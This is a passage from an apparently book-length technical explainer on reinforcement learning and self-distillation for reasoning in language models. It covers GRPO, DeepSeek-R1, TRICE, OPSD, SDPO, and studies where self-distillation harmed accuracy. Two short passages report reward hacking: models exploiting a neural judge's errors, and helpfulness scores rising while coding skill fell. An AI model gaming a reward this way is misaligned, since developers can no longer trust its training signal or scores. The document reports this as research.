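| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

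When all the attempts in a GRPO group are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. A filter would also discard a group of failures, but it would keep all eight solutions from a group of successes, which is how easy questions came to dominate the training data in the experiments of Zhong and colleagues.

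A question is therefore useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. If the model solves it 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has only a 15% chance of including a success. This is one reason to use large groups. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per question than older methods, because the advantage depends entirely on how an attempt compares with the others in its group.

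Subtracting the mean reward makes training less noisy. Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to one. If a model always solves a question, a filter would still make the eight sampled solutions more likely, and these random pushes would cancel out only over many batches. Subtracting the mean removes them, because all eight rewards become zero. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the average gradient's direction, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves.

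GRPO also limits how far the model can move at once. For each attempt, training maximizes

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ) − β·KL.

Here ρᵢ is the attempt's probability under the updated weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1−ε and 1+ε in the objective, so moving an attempt's probability further in the intended direction does not improve the objective. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

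GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimization (PPO) by dropping the second network, usually about as large as the model, that PPO trains to predict the final reward from an unfinished text. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1* that such predictions are especially hard for long rationales, since the model may later revise or contradict what it has written so far. When they compared the two algorithms on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefits are therefore that it needs less memory and tuning.

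### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used GRPO to test whether a model could learn to reason well without example rationales (Guo et al., *Nature*, 2025). The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on human-written solutions, partly because people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to an answer. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

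Guo and colleagues used a short prompt to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for following this format. A program checked final math answers against the known ones and ran code on test cases. Neither reward depended on what the rationale contained. The researchers chose not to use a neural network to judge responses because they had seen models learn to exploit such a network's errors during long training runs, a problem known as reward hacking.

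Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this training cost about $202,000, not including the base model.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The model's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and self-consistency raised accuracy to 86.7%. On MATH, which has five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90%. This is as expected from the advantage formula, since problems that the model nearly always solves seldom produce a group with both correct and incorrect answers.

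The model's responses also grew steadily longer, although nothing rewarded length. This is probably because attempts in which the model checked its work or tried another approach were right more often, so they tended to have positive advantages and training made such behavior more common. Three experts listed words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The model used these words five to seven times as often by the end of training as at the start. But longer responses contain more words of every kind, so this count doesn't show how much more often the model used them per word.

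The word "wait" was almost absent from the model's responses early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues describe this as an "aha moment" that shows the model developing on its own. But at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, which they say caused a jump in response length and accuracy. The higher limit may also explain part of the increase in "wait".

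### From R1-Zero to DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its rationales were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It was also poor at following instructions. To fix these problems, Guo and colleagues trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages:

1. They sampled solutions to thousands of problems from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, rewrote the solutions in a more natural style, following examples that people had edited. People then checked the results, and the researchers fine-tuned V3-Base on them.
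2. They trained this model with GRPO, adding a reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. They sampled several solutions per question from the stage-2 model, kept the correct ones, and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 solutions. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, many from DeepSeek-V3's training data, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the whole set.
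4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning, with automatic checks for reasoning and neural networks that scored helpfulness and safety.

The third stage is rejection sampling on a much larger scale than in the experiments of 2022 and 2023. Like STaR, it starts again from the original pretrained model. The full set has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, including 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, 10,124 in science and 10,395 in logic. Mathematics and code supply about 97% of the reasoning examples, and correct guesses are less common in these subjects than on multiple-choice questions.

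The table shows the percentage of tasks completed after each stage. LiveCodeBench consists of problems from programming contests, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
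| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand edited rationales made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points. The first round of reinforcement learning recovered most of those points. In stage 3, fine-tuning alone raised the base model's score to 78.1%, slightly above the 74.0% scored by the model that wrote its reasoning examples. The difference is only about one problem on a 30-problem exam, but filtered rationales were clearly enough to pass on what the earlier model had gained from reinforcement learning.

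R1 was more readable than R1-Zero but scored lower on a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). To check that R1 hadn't just memorized old exams, Guo and colleagues tested it on the 2025 AIME, which was released after its training. R1 scored 75%.

The last stage also showed why they had avoided neural judges for reasoning. When they trained for longer against the network that scored helpfulness, its scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. They therefore used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. They also tried training on the results of a tree search, but this did not scale.

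Smaller models gained more from training on R1's rationales than from their own reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 800,000 examples, and it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Training on R1's output is distillation, not self-improvement, but its better results explain why developers often train one large model by reinforcement learning and then use its output to train smaller ones.

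### Training reports from 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, first by fine-tuning and then with GRPO. The company then used on-policy distillation to combine more than ten of these teachers into a single student model. This replaced a stage used for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which mixed different kinds of tasks in one round of reinforcement learning.

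In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own response to a question. At each position, the teacher for that kind of question assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight given to teacher i. R1's third stage, by contrast, trained on finished solutions that an earlier model had written.

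This gives the student much more information than GRPO. GRPO gives each attempt a single score, while a teacher provides a probability for every token in a vocabulary of about 128,000, at every position. The student can also learn from questions that it always fails, as long as the teacher handles them better. Using only the teacher's probability for the token that the student wrote takes fewer computing resources, but DeepSeek chose the full set of probabilities because the reduced version gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable.

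If the teachers all started from the same pretrained model as the student, as seems to be the case here, this is self-training in the sense that the model family learns from itself, although each teacher is better than the student in its own area.

*DeepSeek-V4* also describes how DeepSeek controlled response length more deliberately, by training separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort. The specialists had different penalties for long responses and different limits on how much text they could use. The finished model has one mode that answers without extended reasoning and two that reason at greater length. For tasks that a simple program can't check, the model being trained also scores responses against written criteria.

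The company removes mass-produced, automatically generated pages from the web data it uses for pretraining. This reduces the risk of model collapse, in which models get worse after training on too much text from other models. Later in training, the company does use text from its own models, but with a verifier or a teacher to judge it.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, seems to have used a similar method for Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its announcement (Kimi, 2026). Third-party research notes titled *Kimi K3* report that the company began with fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning to train nine experts that differed in subject area and reasoning effort, and combined them by on-policy distillation from several teachers. The company's earlier report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes fine-tuning without images and reinforcement learning on text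 and images together.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models closed and have not published comparable recipes for training them. Outsiders don't know how many of a model's own rationales go into its training or its successor's, how the companies filter them, or what share of the reward comes from automatic checks. DeepSeek, by contrast, let outside scientists examine its models before the *Nature* paper appeared. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* described this as rare for an AI company.

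### Was the reasoning already in the base model?

R1-Zero had no example rationales to imitate during reinforcement learning, but its base model had already seen a great deal of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including much mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say that they didn't deliberately add AI-written text, but that some web pages in the data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. They also say that this exposure to reasoning allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then identify and improve. Critics can therefore argue that reinforcement learning only made checking and backtracking more frequent, rather than creating them.

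GRPO's design supports part of this argument, since each update can act only on text that the model has sampled. But small updates can add up, and after thousands of them a model may often write solutions that it would almost never have produced at the start, much as STaR's model learned to add longer numbers by first learning to add shorter ones.

Guo and colleagues tested a narrower version of the objection, that R1-Zero's long reasoning came from outputs of OpenAI's reasoning models in the web data. They repeated the training with Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for a version with ordinary instruction training. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have depended on o1's reasoning being in the training data. The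 model could still have learned to check and correct its work from other text, such as people's discussions of mathematics problems.

Whether reinforcement learning improves reasoning depends partly on the base model. In early trials at DeepSeek, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and their responses became longer but also more repetitive. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Size isn't the only factor, though, because Qwen2-Math-7B improved with only 7 billion parameters. Its specialization in mathematics may have made up for its size.

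### Habits that help a model improve

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used Countdown, a game in which players combine a set of numbers to reach a target, to look for the relevant differences between base models. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can reach 32 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in exactly the same way, using PPO for 250 steps with four attempts per puzzle. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%.

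They then counted four habits in the models' rationales, using GPT-4o-mini to identify them:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking a problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. Around step 30, its responses became longer and more accurate, and it began to check its work and backtrack more often. Llama rarely did either at any point in training. This supports the view that the habits came from the base model, but Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways that could explain the gap.

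To test whether the habits made the difference, Gandhi and colleagues taught them to Llama before reinforcement learning. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve Countdown puzzles while using particular habits, and fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of its solutions. They made five of these datasets: one with all four habits, one with backtracking alone, and three that combined backtracking with one other habit. After this fine-tuning, Llama improved substantially during reinforcement learning and matched or exceeded the original Qwen. Since all five datasets included backtracking, the experiment doesn't show whether the other habits would have helped without it. Llama also learned the habits from a stronger model, so it did not make the whole improvement on its own.

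Two control datasets showed that writing more was not enough. One had empty rationales, and the other had meaningless placeholder text as long as the real solutions. After training on either, Llama reached only about 30–35%, close to its original result, much as the row of dots had not helped LaMDA. Fine-tuning on empty rationales even harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it already had.

Llama did just as well when its fine-tuning examples showed all four habits but reached only wrong answers. A filter that checks answers would have rejected all of them. At least in this game, how a rationale searches for an answer seems to matter more for preparing a model to learn than whether it finds the right one. Correctness still mattered in the next stage, which mainly rewarded right answers.

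When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning led it to use more backtracking and verification and less subgoal setting and backward chaining. This makes sense for Countdown, where a player can try many combinations and easily check each one, but other tasks may favor different habits. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its results, such as by noting that one was too high, and simply tried combinations until it found the answer. It was still checking its results without saying so, which is another reason to be careful about counting words such as "wait" in R1-Zero's rationales.

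Finally, Gandhi and colleagues tried to teach the habits through more general text. They sampled 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that backtracking and verification were rare. From one collection, they built two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four habits and one with very little of them. They had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pretraining on the first set, Llama improved during reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen had, but after pretraining on the second it improved only a little. Because both sets had the same format, length and rewriting model, the difference is good evidence that the habits themselves helped Llama learn, and that a model can acquire them from text about other mathematics problems.

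## Rationales written with the answer in view

With either filtering or GRPO, the model can't learn from questions it always gets wrong. But the training set contains the right answer to each of these questions, and sometimes a full solution. Several methods add this information to the prompt, have the model write or judge reasoning, and then train it to reason the same way without the answer.

### Rationalization

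Zelikman and colleagues introduced the idea as part of STaR and called it rationalization. It adds a second pass to each round of the loop:

1. A program takes the questions that the model has just failed and adds the right answer to each as a hint. In a multiple-choice question, it writes "CORRECT" beside the right option. In an addition problem, it puts the total before the scratchpad.
2. The model writes a rationale and an answer, guided by example questions that contain the same kind of hint.
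3. The program discards any attempt that still ends in a wrong answer.
4. It deletes the hints from the remaining attempts and adds them to the rationales that the model wrote unaided.

Fine-tuning then treats both kinds of rationale alike. In the question about grapes at the checkout, the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. According to the rationale, the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and a cart fits best. Nothing in the rationale refers to the mark, so it still makes sense without the hint.

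Hints raised GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%, almost matching the fine-tuned GPT-3. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, or about eight more of the 1,319 test problems. One possible reason is that a model can easily justify one of five given options, but when it is given the final number in a word problem, it still has to work out most of the solution.

Hints also helped GPT-J learn addition faster. The model could see the total and only had to fill in the columns leading to it, so it could produce worked examples of long sums even in early rounds, without mastering short ones first. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% of sums right, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on 10,000 sums without scratchpads.

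### How a hint changes the rationales

Without a hint, the model draws a rationale r for question x from p(r|x). A filter keeps the rationales that reach the right answer y, so those that remain follow the distribution

p(r|x,y) = p(r|x) · p(y|x,r) / p(y|x).

The posterior is the probability of each rationale given the question and the right answer. It is highest for rationales that the model might well write unaided and that lead to the answer. Generating rationales without the answer and keeping only those that reach it samples from the posterior exactly, but slowly. Each success takes 1/p(y|x) attempts on average, where p(y|x) is the model's chance of answering correctly, so a question that the model solves 1% of the time takes an average of 100 attempts.

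A hint usually produces a usable rationale in one attempt, but that rationale comes from the distribution of what the model writes when its prompt contains y, which need not match the posterior. For example, suppose an unaided model writes a sound derivation 5% of the time, which always reaches the right answer, and otherwise guesses with a 1% chance of being right. Of the attempts that pass the filter, 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0095), or 84%, are sound. Now suppose that with the answer in view, the model writes a sound derivation 20% of the time and otherwise restates the answer with a plausible-sounding reason. Every attempt now passes the filter, so only 20% of those kept are sound. The hint makes sound derivations four times as common but lowers their share of the training data, because checking the answer no longer tests the reasoning.

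### Sampling from the posterior with TRICE

At Google, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, developed a method called TRICE that uses hints but aims at the posterior. Its objective is the average of log p(y|x) over the training questions. If the rationale itself states the answer, the gradient for one question is

∇log p(y|x) = Σᵣ p(r|x,y) · ∇log p(r|x).

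Training therefore samples from the posterior and makes each sample more likely. The logarithm also changes how much each question counts. STaR's objective adds up plain probabilities, so its gradient weights each question by p(y|x). A question the model solves 5% of the time gets one-eighteenth the weight of one it solves 90% of the time. TRICE removes that factor, so hard questions count as much as easy ones.

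To get the samples, TRICE stores one rationale for each question:

1. Before training, the model writes a first rationale for every question, with the answer as a hint.
2. During training, the current model writes a new rationale for each question in the batch, without a hint.
3. If the new rationale reaches the right answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored one stays.
4. Training makes the stored rationale more likely, skipping any question that has no correct rationale yet.

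Step 3 is a simple case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to draw from directly. The general rule accepts a new sample with probability min(1, p(y|x,r_new) / p(y|x,r_old)). Here that probability is 1 when the new rationale is right, and 0 when it is wrong and the stored one is right. Correct rationales written without the hint gradually replace the hinted ones. Each replacement takes 1/p(y|x) visits to the question on average, so a hinted rationale for a very hard question may remain throughout training, and for those questions TRICE stays close to ordinary rationalization.

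TRICE can also learn from wrong attempts. It subtracts β times the gradient for the new attempt from each update, where β is roughly the share of new attempts in the batch that are right. A correct new attempt counts with weight 1 − β, and the update makes a wrong one less likely. Like subtracting the mean reward in GRPO, this leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes training less noisy, especially once the model is usually right.

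Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. TRICE outperformed STaR and even fine-tuning on rationales written by people. They think STaR did worse partly because it drops hard questions from its training data whenever the model fails to write a successful rationale even with the hint.

### Context distillation

Rationalization is a special case of context distillation, which Snell, Klein and Zhong described in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). As Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains some extra context c, and the student learns from the teacher's outputs with c removed. If x is the question, the aim is

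p_student(output|x) ≈ p_teacher(output|x,c).

In rationalization, the extra information in the prompt, c, is the right answer. It could also be a full solution or an error message. Training a model to behave without c as it does when c is in its prompt is also called self-distillation.

How well this can work depends on what the context adds. A general instruction applies to every question, so a model can learn to follow it without being given it, whereas the answer to one problem doesn't help with the next. A model trained on rationales written with the answer in view can learn useful steps and habits, but it may also learn to write as though it already knew the answer.

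Fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs has two further drawbacks. The student sees only texts that the teacher began well, so it gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. The training text also shows only the token that the teacher wrote at each position, not the other tokens to which the teacher gave a high probability.

### On-policy self-distillation

Zhao and colleagues addressed both drawbacks with on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). For each training problem:

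1. The student reads the problem alone and writes a response.
2. The teacher, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem using its own approach. It then reads the student's response as if it had written that response itself.
3. As in DeepSeek-V4's on-policy distillation, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.

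In one example, the student model must find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher's prompt also states that the derivative is 6x + 2, which equals 14 at that point. If the student wrote a wrong derivative, the teacher would probably give the wrong term a low probability, and training would make the student less likely to write it. The teacher generates no text, so it needs only one pass over the student's response.

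With s for the reference solution, y₍<n₎ for the student's text before position n, and N for the response's length, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σₙ KL( p_T(·|x,s,y₍<n₎) ‖ p_S(·|x,y₍<n₎) ).

Gradients change only the student. Zhao and colleagues kept the teacher's weights fixed at their starting values, which made training more stable. The loss therefore trains the student towards what the original model would write if given the solution, even when the student's final answer is wrong.

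At each position, the KL term sums p_T(v) · log(p_T(v)/p_S(v)) over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence was largest at style words such as "wait", "maybe" and "so". In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.85 at these words and 0.14 at mathematical ones. To keep style from dominating, the researchers capped each token's contribution to the sum. This clipping kept the smallest model's accuracy from declining during training.

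The order of the two distributions in the KL term also mattered. On the 2025 AIME, the smallest model scored 36.7% before training and 43.9% after 50 steps. With the reverse order, which DeepSeek-V4 uses, the model scored only 37.5%.

The experiments used Qwen3 models, which can reason at length in a "thinking mode" or respond more directly. During training, the student had thinking mode off and the teacher had it on. All tests used thinking mode. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT, another student mathematics competition.

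| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the reference solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD, step 100 | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| OPSD, best checkpoint | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

At step 100, OPSD had improved the smallest model by 5.4 points, the middle one by 0.2 and the 8-billion-parameter model by 1.6. The best-checkpoint results are optimistic because they take the highest score on each benchmark separately. On that measure, OPSD beat GRPO by about one point for the two larger models.

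OPSD's clearer advantage is that it uses less compute. It used one response of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, whereas GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. In more than half of GRPO's batches, the responses to each problem soon all received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those batches.

A stronger model had written the reference solutions, so this was not pure self-improvement. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions lowered accuracy at every size, apparently because it taught the models to reason too briefly. The gains therefore depended on how OPSD used the solutions. Zhao and colleagues note that if a problem is so hard that the model can't follow the solution, the teacher can't provide useful guidance.

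### Learning from feedback

Reference solutions are not always available, but a failed attempt often produces other information. For instance, a program that crashes returns an error message with the line number and the input that caused the crash. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used such feedback as the teacher's extra context, a method they called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO).

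After the student attempts a question, the teacher's prompt repeats the question and adds either a correct attempt from the same group or, if there is none, the feedback on the failed attempt. The teacher then assigns new probabilities to the tokens of the student's original attempt. The advantage of a token v at position t is

Aₜ(v) = log [ p(v|x,f,y₍<t₎) / p(v|x,y₍<t₎) ],

where f is the added information. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, its advantage is log 0.1, or about −2.3. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, including those in the steps that were correct.

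In a small example, a model was asked to write a function returning all the numbers from 1 to n. It did, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities then differed from the student's at only a few tokens, even though nobody had shown the teacher a corrected program.

On LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Hübotter and colleagues also trained two models on science questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request, with a correct attempt by the same model as the only extra context. Average accuracy was 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO, and some responses were up to 11 times shorter. On chemistry, an Olmo model reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO, but on biology GRPO did better with both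 models.

SDPO needs at least one success per question when it has only correct attempts to learn from, but not when it also has error messages. The researchers took programming questions so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of including a success, and trained the model on each question separately while it kept trying. With SDPO, the model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as it did by sampling again or continuing a conversation about the errors.

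### Correct rationales that made a model worse

Self-distillation can make responses shorter and more accurate, but Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that in mathematics the responses became shorter while accuracy fell (*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*).

Their first experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They chose 100 problems that the model solved in between one-eighth and one-half of its attempts, and varied the prompt. They counted occurrences of ten words that often express uncertainty: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check".

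| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Average tokens | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up of a correct solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its long reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The rate of uncertainty words also fell, from about 14 per thousand tokens with no help to about 5 with the full solution, so shorter texts don't fully explain the drop. The final write-up alone had little effect on length or wording, although it included the answer. How closely the model can follow the reasoning it is given seems to matter more than whether it is given the answer.

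Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses it had written unaided and, separately, on 800 correct responses it had written with the full solution in view. The table gives accuracy in percent. AMC is an easier competition than AIME, and MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
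| 800 unaided responses | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| 800 responses with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

All 1,600 responses would pass a check of the final answer, but training on one set had little effect, while training on the set written with the solution in view cut accuracy on the 2024 AIME by more than half. The responses in that second set left out the trial and error that a model needs when it has no solution to follow. They were also only a sixth as long, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of fewer uncertainty words from the effect of less reasoning overall.

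SDPO did similar damage. With full solutions as context and about 14,000 different mathematics problems, it cut the same model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME by about 40% of its original value, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. The teacher's predictions diverged most from the student's at words expressing doubt, such as "Hmm", where the divergence was up to 6.8 times the average.

One AIME problem asks how many ways there are to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. The model trained with SDPO found that the two digits in each column must add up to 9, then multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. It left out a condition it had worked out a few lines earlier, that the digits in the top row must add up to 8. The model trained with GRPO kept checking its constraints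 and reached the right answer, 45.

To test whether losing the words causes harm, Kim and colleagues changed GRPO to set a token's advantage to −0.5 or lower whenever the model wrote one of the ten words, even in a correct solution. The model's responses became shorter and its accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing such words can damage reasoning. It does not show that the words themselves improve reasoning, because "wait" and "check" often introduce a second look at a step, and a model that stops writing them may also stop rechecking its steps. But a model can stop commenting on its results and still check them, as Qwen did in the Countdown experiments of Gandhi and colleagues.

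When the teacher was given the solution but told to express more uncertainty, it used 31.4 uncertainty words per response, up from 8.8 but far below the 182.5 of unaided reasoning. Training on this teacher's probabilities still reduced accuracy considerably.

### Thinking models and forks in the reasoning

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of damage with OPSD. They used 15,000 mathematics problems, with full solutions for the teacher, to train five models that reason at length before answering. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the three competitions that Zhao and colleagues used.

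| Thinking model | Before | After OPSD | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 | −1% |

Each training run was repeated with two more random seeds, and all 15 runs ended below the starting accuracy. For OLMo, the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance in the choice of test problems.

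The damage depended on how long the models could reason during the test. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, since their shorter responses were more likely to finish within the limit. At 32,000 tokens or more, the originals had gained more from the extra tokens. The teacher, which could see the solution, also wrote short responses, and these were usually right. The student learned to write short responses too, but it lacked the solution that let the teacher be brief without losing accuracy.

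Kaur and colleagues looked for the cause at "forks", positions where the reasoning could continue in several directions because no next token has a probability above 25%. In a thinking model with 4 billion parameters, forks made up about 8.3% of a typical response. When the teacher had a full solution, their share fell to 3.5%. In a model without a thinking mode, the share stayed near 6%, which may be why OPSD harmed such models less.

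At some points where the reasoning could branch, seeing the solution reversed the teacher's training signal. Two teachers scored the same student response, but only one had seen the solution. In one response that went on to reach the right answer, the teacher with the solution made the word "but" about 300,000 times less likely than the student had, since there is nothing to reconsider when the solution is already given.

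The trained models wrote fewer words of doubt and checking, but the drop was modest after adjusting for response length. Words for verification fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per thousand tokens, and words for backtracking only from 6.45 to 6.29. Total length fell by about a fifth. Kaur and colleagues say their measurements do not prove that the loss of forks caused the drop in accuracy. If it did, their figures suggest that word counts capture only a small part of that loss.

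### A target the student cannot reach

There is also a mathematical reason to expect trouble. The student has to imitate a teacher that has seen a particular solution, but a problem may have several good solutions and the student sees none of them. Its best course is to average the teacher's predictions over all the solutions that the teacher might have seen. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that the loss splits into two parts:

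L_OPSD = KL(averaged teacher ‖ student) + I(next token; solution | question, text so far).

The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the solution changes the teacher's prediction, and training the student cannot reduce it. Suppose that a problem has an algebraic and a geometric solution, and that 90% of the time the teacher starts with the method in the solution it was shown. If the two solutions are equally common, the student's best prediction is 50% for each method, and a divergence of about 0.37 remains however long training continues.

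Since this term does not depend on the student's weights, it adds nothing to the average gradient. But each update uses particular solutions and pulls the student towards them. Yang and colleagues argue that once the student is near the average, these pulls dominate, and the model starts to memorize links between questions and their solutions. In their experiments with a Qwen3 model that reads text and images, OPSD's accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The model also began to refer to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. In one response, this imaginary solution contradicted the model's own calculation, so it started to reconsider.

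They treat the first part of the loss as beneficial, but it can suppress doubt too. If the teacher becomes less likely to write "wait" no matter which solution it has seen, the averaged teacher is also less likely to write it. A student that matched the average perfectly would still learn to be too confident.

### Why the results conflict

Zhao et al. and Kaur et al. trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model by nearly the same method and tested it on the same competitions. One group found a gain of 5.4 points and the other a loss of 6.4 points. When Kim et al. trained this model with SDPO, its accuracy fell 46% from its starting level.

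| Experiment on Qwen3-1.7B | Thinking mode in training | Longest response in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | student off, teacher on | 1,024 tokens | gain |
| Kaur and colleagues | both on | 4,096 tokens | loss |
| Kim and colleagues | both on | 20,480 tokens | loss |

Short training responses are probably not the main cause of the damage. Zhao and colleagues also tried 4,096 tokens and found no consistent difference. Kaur and colleagues, keeping the 4,096-token limit, trained the small model with an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had not seen the solution, and average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the same teacher saw the solution, accuracy fell to 35.0%.

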